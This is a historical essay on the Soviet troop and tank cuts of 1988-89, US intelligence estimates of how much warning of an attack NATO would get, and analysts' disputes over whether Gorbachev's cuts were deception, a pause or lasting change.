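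Shevardnadze had warned the Politburo against this. He said that the Defense Ministry was replacing Gorbachev's promise of an unequivocally defensive structure with a vaguer promise of a "more defensive" posture, and that the Soviet Union would be caught out on every detail. The published excerpts of the minutes record no objection from Gorbachev to the plan for the regiments, so he seems to have known about it, although he may not have considered how it would look to foreigners when they found out.

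The statements about tanks seem to reflect poor planning more than deliberate deception. A government trying to mislead foreigners would presumably give its generals one story and make them keep to it, but Soviet officers contradicted one another within days, and several volunteered the less flattering version. Snetkov spoke openly of storage in April, and Yazov confirmed in July that tanks from Eastern Europe were going to other units. It seems more likely that Moscow made generous promises in January before anyone had decided what to do with several thousand good tanks, and that the army then argued successfully for keeping them.

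On 11 August the delegation visited the 24th Motorized Rifle Division at Yavorov, near the Polish border. The division's officers said they had not yet learned what their new structure would be. General Lobov told the congressmen that tank divisions would have no more artillery than before, but other officers suggested that they would. Lobov may have been misleading his visitors, or the General Staff may not have decided yet.

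Both explanations are partly right. The General Staff softened the cuts, as the experts thought, and Yazov deliberately hid how it was doing so, but he was not hiding a plan to avoid the withdrawal. The tanks were leaving in the promised numbers, and his method removed more of the weapon an invader would most need. A general secretly preserving an invasion plan would have done better to send the infantry home and keep the tanks.

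### Moving a tank and destroying it

Moving a tank from East Germany to the western Soviet Union lengthened the time the Soviet army would need to prepare an attack. As the House Armed Services Committee pointed out, it did not reduce the force the army could field after fully mobilizing, because the army could bring the tank back by train. A tank stored beyond the Urals could also be brought back, but this would take longer because the tank would have to travel further and might need repairs and a crew.

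Replacing a destroyed tank means building another. The committee reported that Soviet factories had produced 3,500 tanks in 1988, so at that rate they would have needed about 18 months to replace the 5,300 tanks that Gorbachev promised to remove from Eastern Europe. Akhromeyev told the committee that production would fall to 1,700 in 1989, which would extend the time needed to just over three years. NATO would have been much more likely to notice three years of tank production than a few weeks of trains carrying tanks west.

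On 10 August, at Sarny in Ukraine, the congressmen watched workers destroy an SS-20 missile launcher under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with American inspectors present. The tank cuts were not subject to comparable inspection. Gorbachev had promised them without a treaty, so inspectors had no right to follow the tanks back to the Soviet Union.

The 1990 treaty closed most of this gap, because withdrawing a tank or taking it out of service did not count as reducing it. Under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the owner had to destroy the tank, convert it to civilian use, put it on permanent display or use it as a target. Inspectors had the right to watch. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing* reductions, from the same source, required the owner to present each tank with its hull, turret and main gun, so the owner could not keep the gun as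 a spare. But the rules covered only equipment that was in the zone when governments signed, and the Soviet army had by then moved a great deal east of the Urals.

The treaty was more lenient about bridges. Each alliance could keep 740 vehicle-launched bridges in active units and put any others in declared storage, which they could generally leave after 42 days' notice. No government had to destroy any. The treaty's list of weapons to be reduced did not include the larger bridges and ferries of the assault crossing units, which had troubled Gorbachev in November 1988, so an outsider who took their withdrawal as a sign of intent would have had to keep checking that they had not returned.

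## How much more warning would NATO have had of an attack?

The Soviet Union could have returned its withdrawn tanks and bridging equipment to East Germany, but this would have taken time. Before invading, it would also have had to bring many other units up to strength, train them and move them. American analysts tried to estimate how many days all this would take. They could do so without deciding whether Gorbachev was sincere, because an invasion would require as many trains and reservists whether the Soviet government had lied about its plans or changed its mind. Their figures depended heavily on their guess about how careful Soviet planners would be.

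Warning time is the time between detecting preparations for an attack and the attack itself. Analysts estimated how long the Warsaw Pact would need to prepare, then subtracted the day or two Western intelligence would take to notice.

### From an invasion plan to a number of days

The American agencies set out their basic figures in June 1984, in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984). They started with the attack that Soviet planners might choose, which they measured in fronts. A companion memorandum, the CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), gives these options:

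| Attack | Divisions | Shortest preparation | More realistic preparation | NATO's time to react to the fastest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fronts | about 40 | 5 to 6 days | 7 to 10 days | 4 days or more |
| Three fronts | about 60 | 8 to 9 days | 10 to 12 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | 85 to 90 | 15 days | up to 3 weeks | at least 13 days |

A few divisions near the border could have attacked about 24 hours after receiving an order. The agencies thought such an attack could easily end in chaos, since the commanders would have had no warning either. They saw little chance that the Pact would try it, and judged that Soviet planners would want to attack with at least three fronts unless the situation was extraordinarily urgent.

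Analysts next had to work out how many divisions the plan needed and when each had to arrive. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Readiness in the Western Theater and its Impact on Operations* (1985) divided the length of the front line by 20 kilometers, the average width of one attacking division's zone, to find how many divisions had to fight on the first day. It then added the divisions that Soviet doctrine held back to keep the advance moving. Some of these would enter the battle on the second or third day after the attack began, and others on the fifth or sixth, when the advance was supposed to be 250 to 350 kilometers deep.

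By this method, an offensive through West Germany and into France would have needed 75 to 90 divisions, with 63 to 74 of them in forward areas, or just arriving there, when the war began. The Pact had 83 suitable divisions in the theater, but too few were in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, so some would have had to come from the western Soviet Union before the attack.

Reinforcements from the western Soviet Union would have taken the longest to prepare. Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe had 85 to 90 percent of their wartime troops and could reach full strength and leave their barracks in two or three days. In the three military districts of the western Soviet Union, 30 of the 38 divisions were "not ready", which meant that most had no more than 40 percent of their wartime troops and relied on reservists for the rest. The reservists could report within a week, but their divisions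 would not yet be able to fight.

The Defense Intelligence Agency gave a fully trained division a score of 100 percent and thought a division needed 85 percent before it could attack effectively. One of the better-staffed skeleton divisions would score 40 percent on the day it finished mobilizing. Four or five days of refresher training for individual soldiers would raise it to 56 percent. Reaching 85 percent would take 23 to 34 days from the start of mobilization, not including the journey west.

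Finally, the agencies had to detect the preparations, which they expected to do within 24 to 48 hours. They had reason to be confident because the preparations would be so large. According to a CIA briefing of September 1988, bringing Pact forces in Eastern Europe opposite central NATO to wartime strength would have meant calling up nearly a million men. Pact armies would also have had to take trucks and other equipment from the civilian economy.

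The agencies were less confident that they could tell what the preparations were for. They wrote in 1984 that hostile intent "might become apparent only in the act of war itself". Warning time was therefore the time NATO would have to respond to evidence of mobilization, and its governments could still waste those days arguing about what the evidence meant.

They also admitted that counting from a "cold start", with every unit in its normal peacetime state, was artificial, because they expected war to follow a crisis. The Soviet army would already have raised its readiness during the crisis, so its final preparations would take less time. The figures were most useful for comparing the Soviet army in different years.

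### The figures before and after the cuts

In September 1989 the agencies updated the 1984 estimate. They now thought the Pact would prefer to attack with five or six fronts, four of them in the first wave. The full table appeared in the National Intelligence Council's memorandum of April 1990. The "after" figures assume that both the Soviet Union and its allies completed the reductions they had announced.

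| Days of preparation | 1984 estimate | Reassessed, before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fronts in the first wave, without full training | 10 to 12 | 7 to 14 | 9 to 16 |
| Three fronts in the first wave, with training | no total given | 14 to 21 | 35 to 45 |
| Four fronts in the first wave, without full training | not addressed | 14 to 21 | 18 to 25 |
| Four fronts in the first wave, with training | not addressed | 28 to 35 | 40 to 50 |

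"With training" means the minimum training that the agencies thought units needed for offensive combat. The shorter figures cover only calling up reservists and moving units into place.

The cuts added the most warning for a three-front attack preceded by training, raising it from two or three weeks to five or six. Before the cuts, the Pact could have formed most of the three fronts from divisions already in Eastern Europe. Afterward, it would have had to replace the withdrawn Soviet divisions and the disbanding East European ones with skeleton divisions from the western Soviet Union. Any attack that depended on those divisions would have had to wait for them to train, however many fronts it had. This probably explains why the three-front and four-front figures ended up only five days apart.

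If the Soviets skipped the training, the cuts added only two days to the preparation for a three-front attack and four days for a four-front one. The agencies thought Soviet planners would consider such an attack highly risky because so many of the soldiers would be reservists fresh from civilian life. But the agencies could not rule out that Soviet leaders might feel compelled to attack after only 18 to 25 days of preparation.

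How much warning NATO gained therefore depended on whether the Soviet army would wait a month for its reservists to train. Some evidence suggested it would not. Emigrants who had served in skeleton units and seen their mobilization plans told the Defense Intelligence Agency that the plans allowed very little time for training. The agency's analysts thought this training was mostly refresher work for individual soldiers. They suggested it might be enough for easier tasks later in the fighting, such as pursuing a beaten enemy or holding captured ground.

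Adding four or five days of refresher training to the estimate for a four-front attack without training gives a preparation time of roughly three to four weeks after the cuts. That is well short of the 40 to 50 days the agencies put first, and only about four days longer than preparing the same attack would have taken before the cuts.

The agencies still had a good reason to prefer the longer figure. The emigrants were describing divisions that would follow others into battle. After the cuts, more of these divisions would have had to fight in the first wave, against NATO troops who had not yet taken heavy losses, so a cautious general would want them better trained. But the estimate of 40 to 50 days assumed a prudent Soviet command, and NATO could not count on that much time if Moscow was desperate.

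### How much of the gain came from Soviet cuts?

In December 1989, senators heard about a new estimate of how much warning NATO would have of a major offensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Turmoil in the East Bloc* (1989) reported that it was at least five weeks, compared with an earlier assumption of 10 to 14 days. A large part of the difference had nothing to do with Gorbachev's withdrawals.

In September 1989 the CIA and its partner agencies gave three reasons why warning times had grown even before the cuts:

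- The Soviets thought NATO had become stronger, so they would want a larger attack.
- American analysts understood better how the Soviet army would move from peace to war.
- The Soviet army had become less ready in peacetime.

The third was a real change in the Soviet army, but it predated Gorbachev's promises. The Soviets had accepted lower readiness in exchange for a larger force that would be more powerful once fully prepared. Their forces in Central Europe were about 170,000 troops short of wartime strength.

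At the midpoints of the ranges, the attack the agencies emphasized in 1984 would have taken about 11 days to prepare, and the one they emphasized in 1989 would have taken about 45 days once the cuts were made. Roughly 20 of the 34 extra days came from the reassessment and 14 from the cuts.

The proportions are very different for a three-front attack. The midpoint rises from 11 days to 17 or 18 with the reassessment, and then to 40 with the cuts, so the cuts account for more than three-quarters of the increase. Their true share is even larger, because the 1984 figure left out training and the later ones included it. Without training, the reassessment hardly changed the figure.

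If Soviet planners would have insisted on attacking with four fronts anyway, Gorbachev's withdrawals gave NATO about two more weeks of warning. But a NATO commander also had to prepare for the fastest attack that had a reasonable chance of working. Before the cuts, that was a three-front attack after two or three weeks of preparation. The cuts largely removed that option, which gave him about three more weeks of warning.

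The reassessment contained less new information than readers might infer from the figures. The agencies had written in 1984 that low-strength units would need about 30 days to train for an offensive, plus time to move, but they left this out of the totals for each attack. In 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that the Pact would need about two weeks to prepare for a rapid attack, and about a month if it trained all its forces to the standard of those in East Germany. By 1989 the agencies had mainly changed their view of which of these options the Soviets would choose.

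Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained at the December hearing that analysts had noticed the underlying trends in early 1988 without telling Congress. Paul Wolfowitz, the undersecretary of defense, attributed the longer warning to better American intelligence and stronger NATO defenses, and acknowledged that agencies had spent months disputing how to interpret the raw information. NATO's governments had therefore been planning for a shorter warning than some of their own analysts' work implied, and they would have had more time than they thought even without Gorbachev's speech in New York.

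### From a two-week threat to no significant threat

The agencies' overall judgments changed quickly between February 1989 and April 1990. In the February estimate, the CIA and its partners expected the tank withdrawals to lengthen the two to three weeks the Soviets already needed to prepare an attack, because they would first have to bring most of two fronts forward from their own territory. The Soviet Union would still be able to strike deep into NATO territory, but only after a general mobilization.

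By November 1989, the agencies had concluded that the cuts would "virtually eliminate" the Soviet ability to attack at short notice (within 24 to 48 hours). They called that ability "already limited", which fits their doubts in 1984 about such an attack. They also thought governments would have a better chance of managing a crisis before it became a war, because the Soviets would need longer to prepare.

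This judgment applied to a ground invasion. The agencies had estimated in 1984 that the Pact could launch a large air attack within 72 hours, although they thought it very unlikely to do so without a ground offensive. In November 1989 they found that the cuts in aircraft would not further weaken Soviet offensive air operations. By the following spring, half the light bombers based near NATO had moved to the western Soviet Union, but the agencies noted that these bombers could return quickly.

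Although an invasion had become slower and more visible, the November memorandum judged that the Soviet General Staff, given enough time to prepare, would still have "mid-to-high-level confidence" in its ability to carry out a deep offensive in central Europe. The offensive would use up forces from the western Soviet Union that the generals might need elsewhere, which would severely limit their options in a war on several fronts.

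Five months later, the National Intelligence Council concluded that the Pact "does not at this time represent a significant offensive threat to NATO". The Soviet army had changed too little over the winter to explain such a large shift in assessment. Considering only the withdrawals Gorbachev had originally announced, the Council still thought a deep offensive was possible after a lengthy mobilization. It wrote that events in Eastern Europe had "an even greater effect".

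Soviet plans had always relied heavily on the Warsaw Pact allies. East European forces made up nearly half of the first wave in Central Europe, and Soviet reinforcements needed local railways and security services to reach the front. In 1984 the agencies believed that a wartime command agreement would make allied units respond almost automatically to orders from Moscow. They also thought the Soviets were unlikely to start a war unless they could reasonably expect most Pact forces to take part.

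By the spring of 1990, friendly governments had gone from much of Eastern Europe, and Soviet planners had to consider that people might obstruct their trains on the way to the front. A Polish or Czechoslovak division that refused to fight would leave as large a gap as one that had disbanded, and Soviet units might have to guard the railways rather than advance.

The agencies' estimate of 40 to 50 days of warning described Eastern Europe as it was in September 1989. They said political change would probably increase the warning time but gave no new figure, and they admitted that events had outpaced their ability to assess the consequences. Not giving a figure was sensible, because their method could account for a division that needed 30 days of training but had no good way to account for a Soviet ally that might not join the attack.

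The November judgment rested on the cuts alone, so it is a fairer measure of what Gorbachev's promises achieved than the April judgment or the full withdrawal.

### What if NATO had shrunk too?

All the 1989 figures assumed that NATO would keep the forces it had. This assumption affected the first step of the method, because Soviet planners needed four fronts only if NATO was strong enough to stop three. The agencies warned that if NATO cut its forces outside a treaty, the Soviets might decide that a smaller and quicker attack would be enough, which would give NATO less warning.

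A weaker NATO would have made an invasion easier to sustain as well as quicker to prepare. In February 1989 the CIA and its partners calculated that if NATO's forward defenses collapsed within three days, the Pact had enough ammunition in the theater for up to 90 days of operations. If a breakthrough took two weeks of heavy fighting, the supply would last only 30 to 45 days in total.

The assumption that NATO would maintain its forces was already in doubt by the end of 1989. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Bush had ordered a 2 percent cut in military spending after inflation for 1991, and that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had told the services to prepare for another $155 billion in cuts over the following three years. Longer warning was an obvious argument for spending less on forces kept ready in Europe, but cutting those forces would weaken one of the conditions that had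 produced the longer warning.

Even so, NATO did not necessarily have to keep every soldier. The agencies gave no figures for a smaller NATO, but a 2 percent budget cut was unlikely to shorten the warning by several weeks. NATO could use five weeks of warning to call up reservists and bring troops from the United States, so it could replace some active units with reserves and still meet an attack in strength. Cutting both the active units and the means of reinforcing them would have been more dangerous.

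The agencies expected that a treaty leaving the two alliances with equal forces would considerably lengthen the time Moscow needed to prepare an attack. But they also thought Moscow could regain some speed by spending the money it saved on keeping a smaller army fully manned and well equipped. That army could attack for limited objectives, giving NATO about as much warning as it was used to. They thought Soviet planners would find such an attack unattractive, because the risk of nuclear war would far outweigh any small gain of territory.

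In November 1989 there was no sign of such a change. The agencies expected Soviet divisions in East Germany to stay at about 85 percent of their wartime strength, because Gorbachev's troop cuts and the new infantry regiments left no men to bring the divisions to full strength.

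## Did analysts see deception, a breathing space or a lasting change?

American analysts could estimate warning time without knowing why Gorbachev was cutting his forces, but NATO's governments needed to know his reasons before deciding how far to cut their own. If the Soviet army was likely to grow again in ten years, a Western country that disbanded divisions and canceled new weapons might regret it. By October 1989 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that the withdrawal from Eastern Europe was real, but American analysts still disagreed about what Moscow wanted from it and how long the change would last.

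### Four explanations for the same cuts

Some skeptics thought Gorbachev was mainly trying to influence NATO. The crudest form of this view, that the tanks would never leave, was untenable by the end of the summer of 1989. More careful skeptics accepted that the withdrawals were real but asked what Moscow hoped to gain from them. NATO was planning long-range precision weapons that worried Soviet officers, and would soon decide whether to modernize its short-range nuclear missile, Lance. Moscow would gain more than it lost if giving up some aging tanks persuaded Western voters to stop paying for such weapons. In April 1989 the CIA and its partner agencies wrote that blocking NATO's new short-range nuclear weapons would be "a top priority" for Moscow. They also saw no decline in Soviet spying. Moscow printed less disinformation in its own newspapers, but it was still covertly placing stories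 abroad that accused the United States of inventing the AIDS virus.

Other analysts thought the Soviet Union was really retreating from the competition, but only temporarily. Khrushchev and Brezhnev had both eased tensions with the West, and Brezhnev had then used the calmer 1970s to become more assertive in the Third World. Soviet officers also had reason to accept a pause, because their future weapons depended on the technologies Gorbachev hoped to improve. The agencies expected him to buy fewer weapons but keep spending heavily on military research.

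General Robert Herres, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, took a similar view in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Soviet Empire Seeks a Course* (1989). He thought the Soviets wanted to make their forces "more capable and effective and professional". In the same article Richard Perle, a hawkish former Pentagon official, recommended a similar approach for the United States, which would take short-term risks, such as cutting the standing army, to protect its technological base for the turn of the century. Perle's advice makes a Soviet breathing space more plausible, since a government that expects a harder contest later may sensibly shrink its army now. But Perle recommended this policy without planning an attack, so adopting it is little evidence of whether a government is aggressive.

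The economic explanation was simpler. Gorbachev had first tried to make the defense sector more efficient without cutting it, and growth had not recovered. By 1988 consumers were increasingly dissatisfied, and planners faced deadlines for the 1991–95 five-year plan, so he had to decide soon how much the military would get. The army was also short of suitable recruits. Low birth rates during the Second World War had produced a small generation of parents, and the number of draft-age men reached its lowest point in 1987.

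In September 1989 the National Intelligence Council's analysts estimated that a treaty on conventional forces could save Moscow up to 15 to 18 billion rubles a year, almost as much as the country invested in machine-building and more than half of what it invested in housing. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy, but only a few bare-bones accounts of the economic pressures.

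The most hopeful analysts thought Soviet leaders had changed their minds about what made their country safe. On this view, Gorbachev and his allies had concluded that the Soviet military buildup was excessive and had provoked a Western one, and they no longer accepted the Marxist teaching that capitalist countries were bound to be militaristic. Some of this "new thinking" dated from Khrushchev's time, and Soviet academics had continued to discuss it under Brezhnev, often borrowing from Western writers, so Gorbachev had not invented it for foreign audiences in 1987. Forsberg (1999) takes a similar view in *Power, interests and trust*, arguing that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust.

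A Soviet leader could have had all four motives at once, so analysts had to decide which would still matter if the others disappeared.

### Why the majority put economics first

In February 1989 the CIA and its partners judged that the cuts had several motives, the main one being to free money and manpower for the civilian economy. They also thought Gorbachev wanted to push NATO toward negotiated reductions and to persuade Western voters to stop supporting larger military budgets.

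Their best argument against a purely political explanation was that Gorbachev had offered more than he needed to. If he had wanted only a propaganda success, they wrote, withdrawing six tank divisions from Central Europe "would have been sufficient". The other cuts were less visible to Western voters and more disruptive to his own army.

The distribution of the troop cuts supports this argument. Of the 500,000 men, 240,000 were to come from west of the Urals, 200,000 from the eastern Soviet Union and 60,000 from the south, so more than half of the cut would fall outside the area NATO cared most about. The evidence is not conclusive, because Gorbachev also wanted better relations with China, and the 60,000 were probably men already returning from Afghanistan. Still, a leader who cared only about West German opinion would have had little reason to remove 200,000 men from the east.

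The agencies thought that slowing NATO's modernization probably mattered more to Moscow over the long term than the direct savings from the unilateral cuts. If NATO bought fewer advanced weapons, the Soviet Union could spend less on matching them. Evidence of a campaign to weaken support for NATO's weapons was therefore consistent with a genuine wish to save money.

In an October 1989 memorandum, the National Intelligence Council changed the emphasis. It judged that Moscow was making the reductions mostly so that Western countries would feel less threatened and the treaty talks would keep moving, although it also called Gorbachev's economic agenda "an overriding consideration". The two papers are compatible if Moscow was using Western goodwill to get a treaty and expected the treaty to provide most of its savings.

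### The DIA director's dissents

The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed with the February estimate on two points. First, he accepted that the changes in the Soviet Union were significant, but thought large unilateral cuts in military spending, beyond those Moscow had already announced, were less likely than the majority implied, particularly in the longer term. New Soviet policies might turn out to be important, but given the evidence so far and the uncertainty about the future, he thought American planners should give as much weight to what had stayed the same in Soviet military policy as to what had changed.

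His other dissent concerned reasonable sufficiency. The majority thought Gorbachev had promoted the idea mainly to gain control over defense spending. The director agreed that Moscow wanted to avoid the cost of an unrestrained arms race, but he thought its primary aims were to lay the basis for arms reduction proposals, raise Western hopes of substantial force cuts and undermine support for NATO's modernization. He expected the long-term importance of sufficiency to depend primarily on the West's response to Soviet initiatives and on progress in arms control. If Gorbachev had not achieved his minimum goals by the mid-1990s, the director thought the Soviets would most likely return to their traditional approach, despite its extremely high costs, and invest heavily in a new generation of weapons and in modernizing their forces.

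The majority expected sufficiency to become a lasting part of Soviet policy by the turn of the century, and thought the ground forces were highly unlikely to start growing again before then. It thought the idea's future depended on Gorbachev's reforms at home. The April estimate went further, noting that Gorbachev and his colleagues had made clear they would continue "whether or not the West reciprocates".

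This disagreement was more useful than a general argument about sincerity because each side named what it thought would make the policy last or fail. If the director was right, a Western refusal to negotiate might help push Moscow back toward a buildup. His dissent therefore supported caution about future Soviet forces more than it supported ignoring Soviet offers. Nobody could test his forecast for the mid-1990s, or the majority's for the end of the century, because both assumed the Soviet Union would still exist.

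### The split of April 1989

The April estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Towards the West* (1989), dealt with Soviet policy toward the West as a whole. Historians later published an excerpt with an introduction that places the estimate amid a dispute within the new Bush administration. Some advisers wanted to support Gorbachev's reforms, while others suspected him of trying to divide the United States from its allies. According to the introduction, the estimate may have encouraged the administration to test what he said.

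The agencies broadly agreed that over the next five to seven years Gorbachev would stay in power, Soviet military spending would fall and Moscow would avoid confrontation. They disagreed about what would come afterward.

| | A tactical pause | A fundamental rethinking |
|---|---|---|
| Why policy had changed | The country needed a rest from the competition | Leaders had redefined the national interest, though tactics also played a part |
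| Communist ideology | Its hostility to capitalist countries would endure | Gorbachev was revising its central ideas |
| Earlier reforms | They had failed, and earlier periods of détente had been brief | They were much shallower than Gorbachev's |
| Main evidence | Resistance in the party, the army and the security services | The withdrawal from Afghanistan and tolerance of power sharing in Eastern Europe |
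| What would happen next | A serious risk of renewed assertiveness once the economy improved | Enough momentum for lasting change, despite temporary reversals |

The analysts who saw only a pause thought it could last into the next century. This made their view hard to refute, because they, too, expected several years of good behavior. It also made the disagreement less urgent for a president planning the next defense budget.

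Soviet leaders were having a similar argument. Reformers wanted a decisive break with confrontation. Many orthodox officials agreed that the country needed a "breathing space" but thought a limited accommodation with the West would provide it. Both groups of American analysts were therefore describing views that powerful people in Moscow held. To predict Soviet policy, the analysts had to judge both what Gorbachev believed and who would win the argument.

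Most analysts thought that reform, if it continued, would probably change Soviet behavior permanently, whether or not the leaders intended this. Once the army had lost its claim on the budget and the public had got used to criticizing the government, any later leader would find it harder to go back. The agencies thought a more orthodox successor would slow reform and avoid unilateral concessions, but saw little chance of a return to a major military buildup.

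### Three things to watch

The agencies listed three signs by which they would judge Soviet progress over the next two to three years. By the end of 1991 the results were mixed:

| Sign | Spring 1990 | End of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet acceptance of real liberalization in Eastern Europe | Communist governments had lost power and the Soviet army had not intervened | Moscow had gone much further than the agencies expected |
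| Full implementation of the announced force cuts | The agencies expected completion on schedule | Much larger withdrawals had overtaken the original promise |
| Substantial conversion of the defense industry to civilian production | Plans existed, with serious practical obstacles | Conversion was still far from complete |

Eastern Europe was the most revealing of the three. A leader who wanted a few quiet years before resuming the competition could give up tanks, but he would later need his allies' bases and railways. The Soviet army had crushed reform movements in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 Gorbachev did not use the hundreds of thousands of troops it still had in the region.

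The April estimate had warned that sudden moves toward independence would strengthen support in Moscow for a crackdown. It had also predicted that Moscow would not condone serious steps toward German reunification, which took place 18 months later. Gorbachev's restraint is strong evidence that he was not preserving the old empire for later use, but weaker evidence that he had planned to give it up, since events moved faster than he or the agencies expected.

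The force cuts were a less useful test, because a leader seeking a pause or trying to influence NATO would also have had good reason to complete them. Analysts would have learned more if the Soviet Union had failed to carry them out.

Slow conversion from military to civilian production was poor evidence of Soviet bad faith, because even a leader who sincerely wanted conversion might have achieved little of it. In September 1989 the Council's analysts had considerable doubt that the Soviets could move resources effectively from military to civilian work. Factories had specialized equipment, skilled workers were hard to transfer, and civilian industry already used labor badly.

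The agencies thought the most reliable signs would take longer to appear: a legislature that supervised defense policy, published data on military spending, progress toward the rule of law and freedom to travel. Some of this had begun by autumn 1989. The Soviet parliament had a new committee on defense and security, and Akhromeyev said it would soon hold the country's first full hearings on the military budget. Such changes are harder to reverse secretly than a troop withdrawal, because people outside the government notice when they lose the right to ask questions.

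General Herres looked for more military signs. He wanted to see the Soviets cut their bridging units, reduce their stocks of fuel, ammunition and spare parts in Poland and East Germany, and demobilize the mobile radar and air defense units that protect advancing troops. The stocks were a particularly good sign to look for, because an army cannot sustain a long offensive without large quantities of ammunition near the front.

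### Rising spending and falling tank production

Soviet military spending was the skeptics' best evidence. The agencies estimated that it had grown by about 3 percent a year in real terms since 1985, and that purchases of weapons and equipment had grown by about 3 to 4 percent a year. In February 1989 they had not yet seen any cut or delay in a major weapons program that they could trace to Gorbachev's economic plans. DIA data that the House Armed Services Committee published show what was coming out of the factories:

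| Soviet production | 1985 | 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 3,000 | 3,500 | +17% |
| Armored combat vehicles | 4,200 | 5,250 | +25% |
| Self-propelled field artillery and mortars | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |

According to the agencies, Soviet factories built more tanks in 1988 than in any other year since the Second World War. Gorbachev promised that same year to remove 10,000 tanks from Europe.

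High production in 1988 does not show what Gorbachev intended for 1989. These figures end in the month of his speech, and the agencies thought he had decided only during 1988 to shift more resources to consumers.

Gorbachev's promise to cut the defense budget by 14.2 percent was hard to check. Pentagon and intelligence officials said that the published Soviet budget left out much of the spending on research and new weapons. Akhromeyev conceded that the Defense Ministry could not calculate its spending accurately while the state set artificially low prices for materials and finished goods.

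The agencies estimated Soviet military spending at 124 billion rubles in 1988. By that estimate, the 14.2 percent cut Gorbachev had announced would require savings of about 17.6 billion rubles. The agencies calculated that the unilateral cuts, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles could together save about 7.5 billion a year. To carry out the full cut, Gorbachev would have to find another 10 billion, and the agencies expected much of it to come from buying fewer weapons, especially tanks and aircraft.

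Tank production was therefore a better test than the budget, because analysts could estimate the number of tanks without knowing what a ruble was worth. If factories built tanks at Holmes's annual rate of over 3,500 in the first quarter of 1989, they would have had to cut output to about 275 a quarter for the rest of the year to match Akhromeyev's figure of 1,700. That would have been less than a third of the earlier rate, and Western analysts could hardly have missed so steep a fall.

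On 14 September Defense Secretary Cheney said publicly that Soviet production of some conventional weapons, including tanks, was declining. He did not confirm Akhromeyev's figure, but his statement carries weight because he was skeptical of Gorbachev. He had earlier predicted that the Soviet leader "would ultimately fail" and be replaced by someone far more hostile to the West. He also told American veterans that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was more formidable than when Gorbachev took power. His two claims about weapons could both be true, since the agencies expected Moscow to cut conventional forces more deeply than nuclear ones.

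Falling tank production was strong evidence that the withdrawals were not a deception, because a government that planned to replace the withdrawn tanks would have kept production high. It was much weaker evidence on whether Soviet leaders wanted a temporary pause or a lasting change, because a leader with either aim would have cut production.

### How the allies saw the threat

In the special estimate of November 1988, American analysts judged that France would be the ally most resistant to Soviet initiatives, with Britain "a strong second". They thought West Germany would be the most responsive of the major allies, because it wanted to spend less on defense and to reduce the risk of becoming Europe's nuclear battlefield.

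This forecast was about governments and voters, so it is only indirect evidence of what British or West German intelligence officers believed. It also reflects an American worry that West Germany would be too easily persuaded. But a West German government could want a different policy from Washington's without trusting Gorbachev more. Short-range nuclear weapons would probably have exploded on German soil, so West Germany had more to lose than the United States if NATO modernized them and a war followed. It also had more to lose if NATO weakened its defenses too soon.

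By September 1989 the National Intelligence Council's analysts thought West European leaders and publics already saw a smaller military threat. They expected those governments to keep reducing their forces, even beyond the cuts a treaty would require. They thought the changes in Western Europe would cause the United States more direct policy problems than anything happening in the East, unless there was an upheaval in Eastern Europe, which came within weeks.

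The Soviet cuts also looked larger in NATO's published figures than in American figures. The House committee used NATO's *Conventional Forces in Europe: The Facts*, which left out equipment in storage, while the CIA's artillery total included antitank guns and guns in depots.

| Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone | Soviet total, NATO figures | Promised cut as a share | Soviet total, CIA figures | Promised cut as a share |
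|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 37,000 | 27% | 44,000 | 23% |
| Artillery | 33,000 | 26% | 52,500 | 16% |

Both sets of figures could have been right. NATO's was closer to what the Soviet army could use at short notice, and the CIA's to what it might bring into a long war. The same promised cut could therefore be a quarter of Soviet artillery by NATO's count and a sixth by the CIA's.

### Why the same facts divided people

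Political scientists have tried to explain how one state can convince another that it means no harm. Kydd (2000) developed a mathematical theory of reassurance and applied it to Gorbachev. In this theory, a state can build trust by making a sacrifice or taking a risk. This works as a signal if a trustworthy state is more willing than an untrustworthy one to take risks for cooperation. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), the signal must involve a sacrifice large enough to be credible but small enough for a well-meaning state to risk.

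The effect on an observer depends on three judgments. Let *p* be the probability that Gorbachev is sincere, as the observer sees it before the cuts. Let *g* be the probability that a sincere leader would make such cuts, and *d* the probability that an insincere one would. After seeing the cuts, the observer should put the probability that he is sincere at

*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

Some invented numbers show how people can disagree without anyone being irrational:

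| Observer | *p* | *g* | *d* | After one cut | After a second, similar cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, but thinks a bluff this expensive is unlikely | 30% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 87% |
| Very suspicious, but agrees that such a bluff is unlikely | 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% | 64% |
| Doubtful, and thinks an insincere leader would gladly pay this price | 30% | 80% | 70% | 33% | 36% |

The very suspicious observer changes his mind if the cuts continue. The observer in the last row began with less suspicion but hardly changes his view, because he thinks almost any Soviet leader would have made the same cuts. The example treats the second cut as independent of the first, so it somewhat overstates how persuasive the cuts would be.

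In the February estimate, the majority thought a leader who wanted only publicity would have stopped at withdrawing six divisions, so they took the further cuts as evidence that Moscow wanted more than that. The DIA director thought Moscow could gain a great deal from slowing NATO's modernization, so an insincere leader might well make the further cuts too.

Economic need made the promised cuts more believable, because it gave Gorbachev a selfish reason to carry them out. But it also made them weaker evidence of peaceful intentions, because a hostile leader with the same failing economy might have made them too. An analyst could therefore be confident that Gorbachev would make the cuts without knowing how the Soviet Union would act if its economy recovered.

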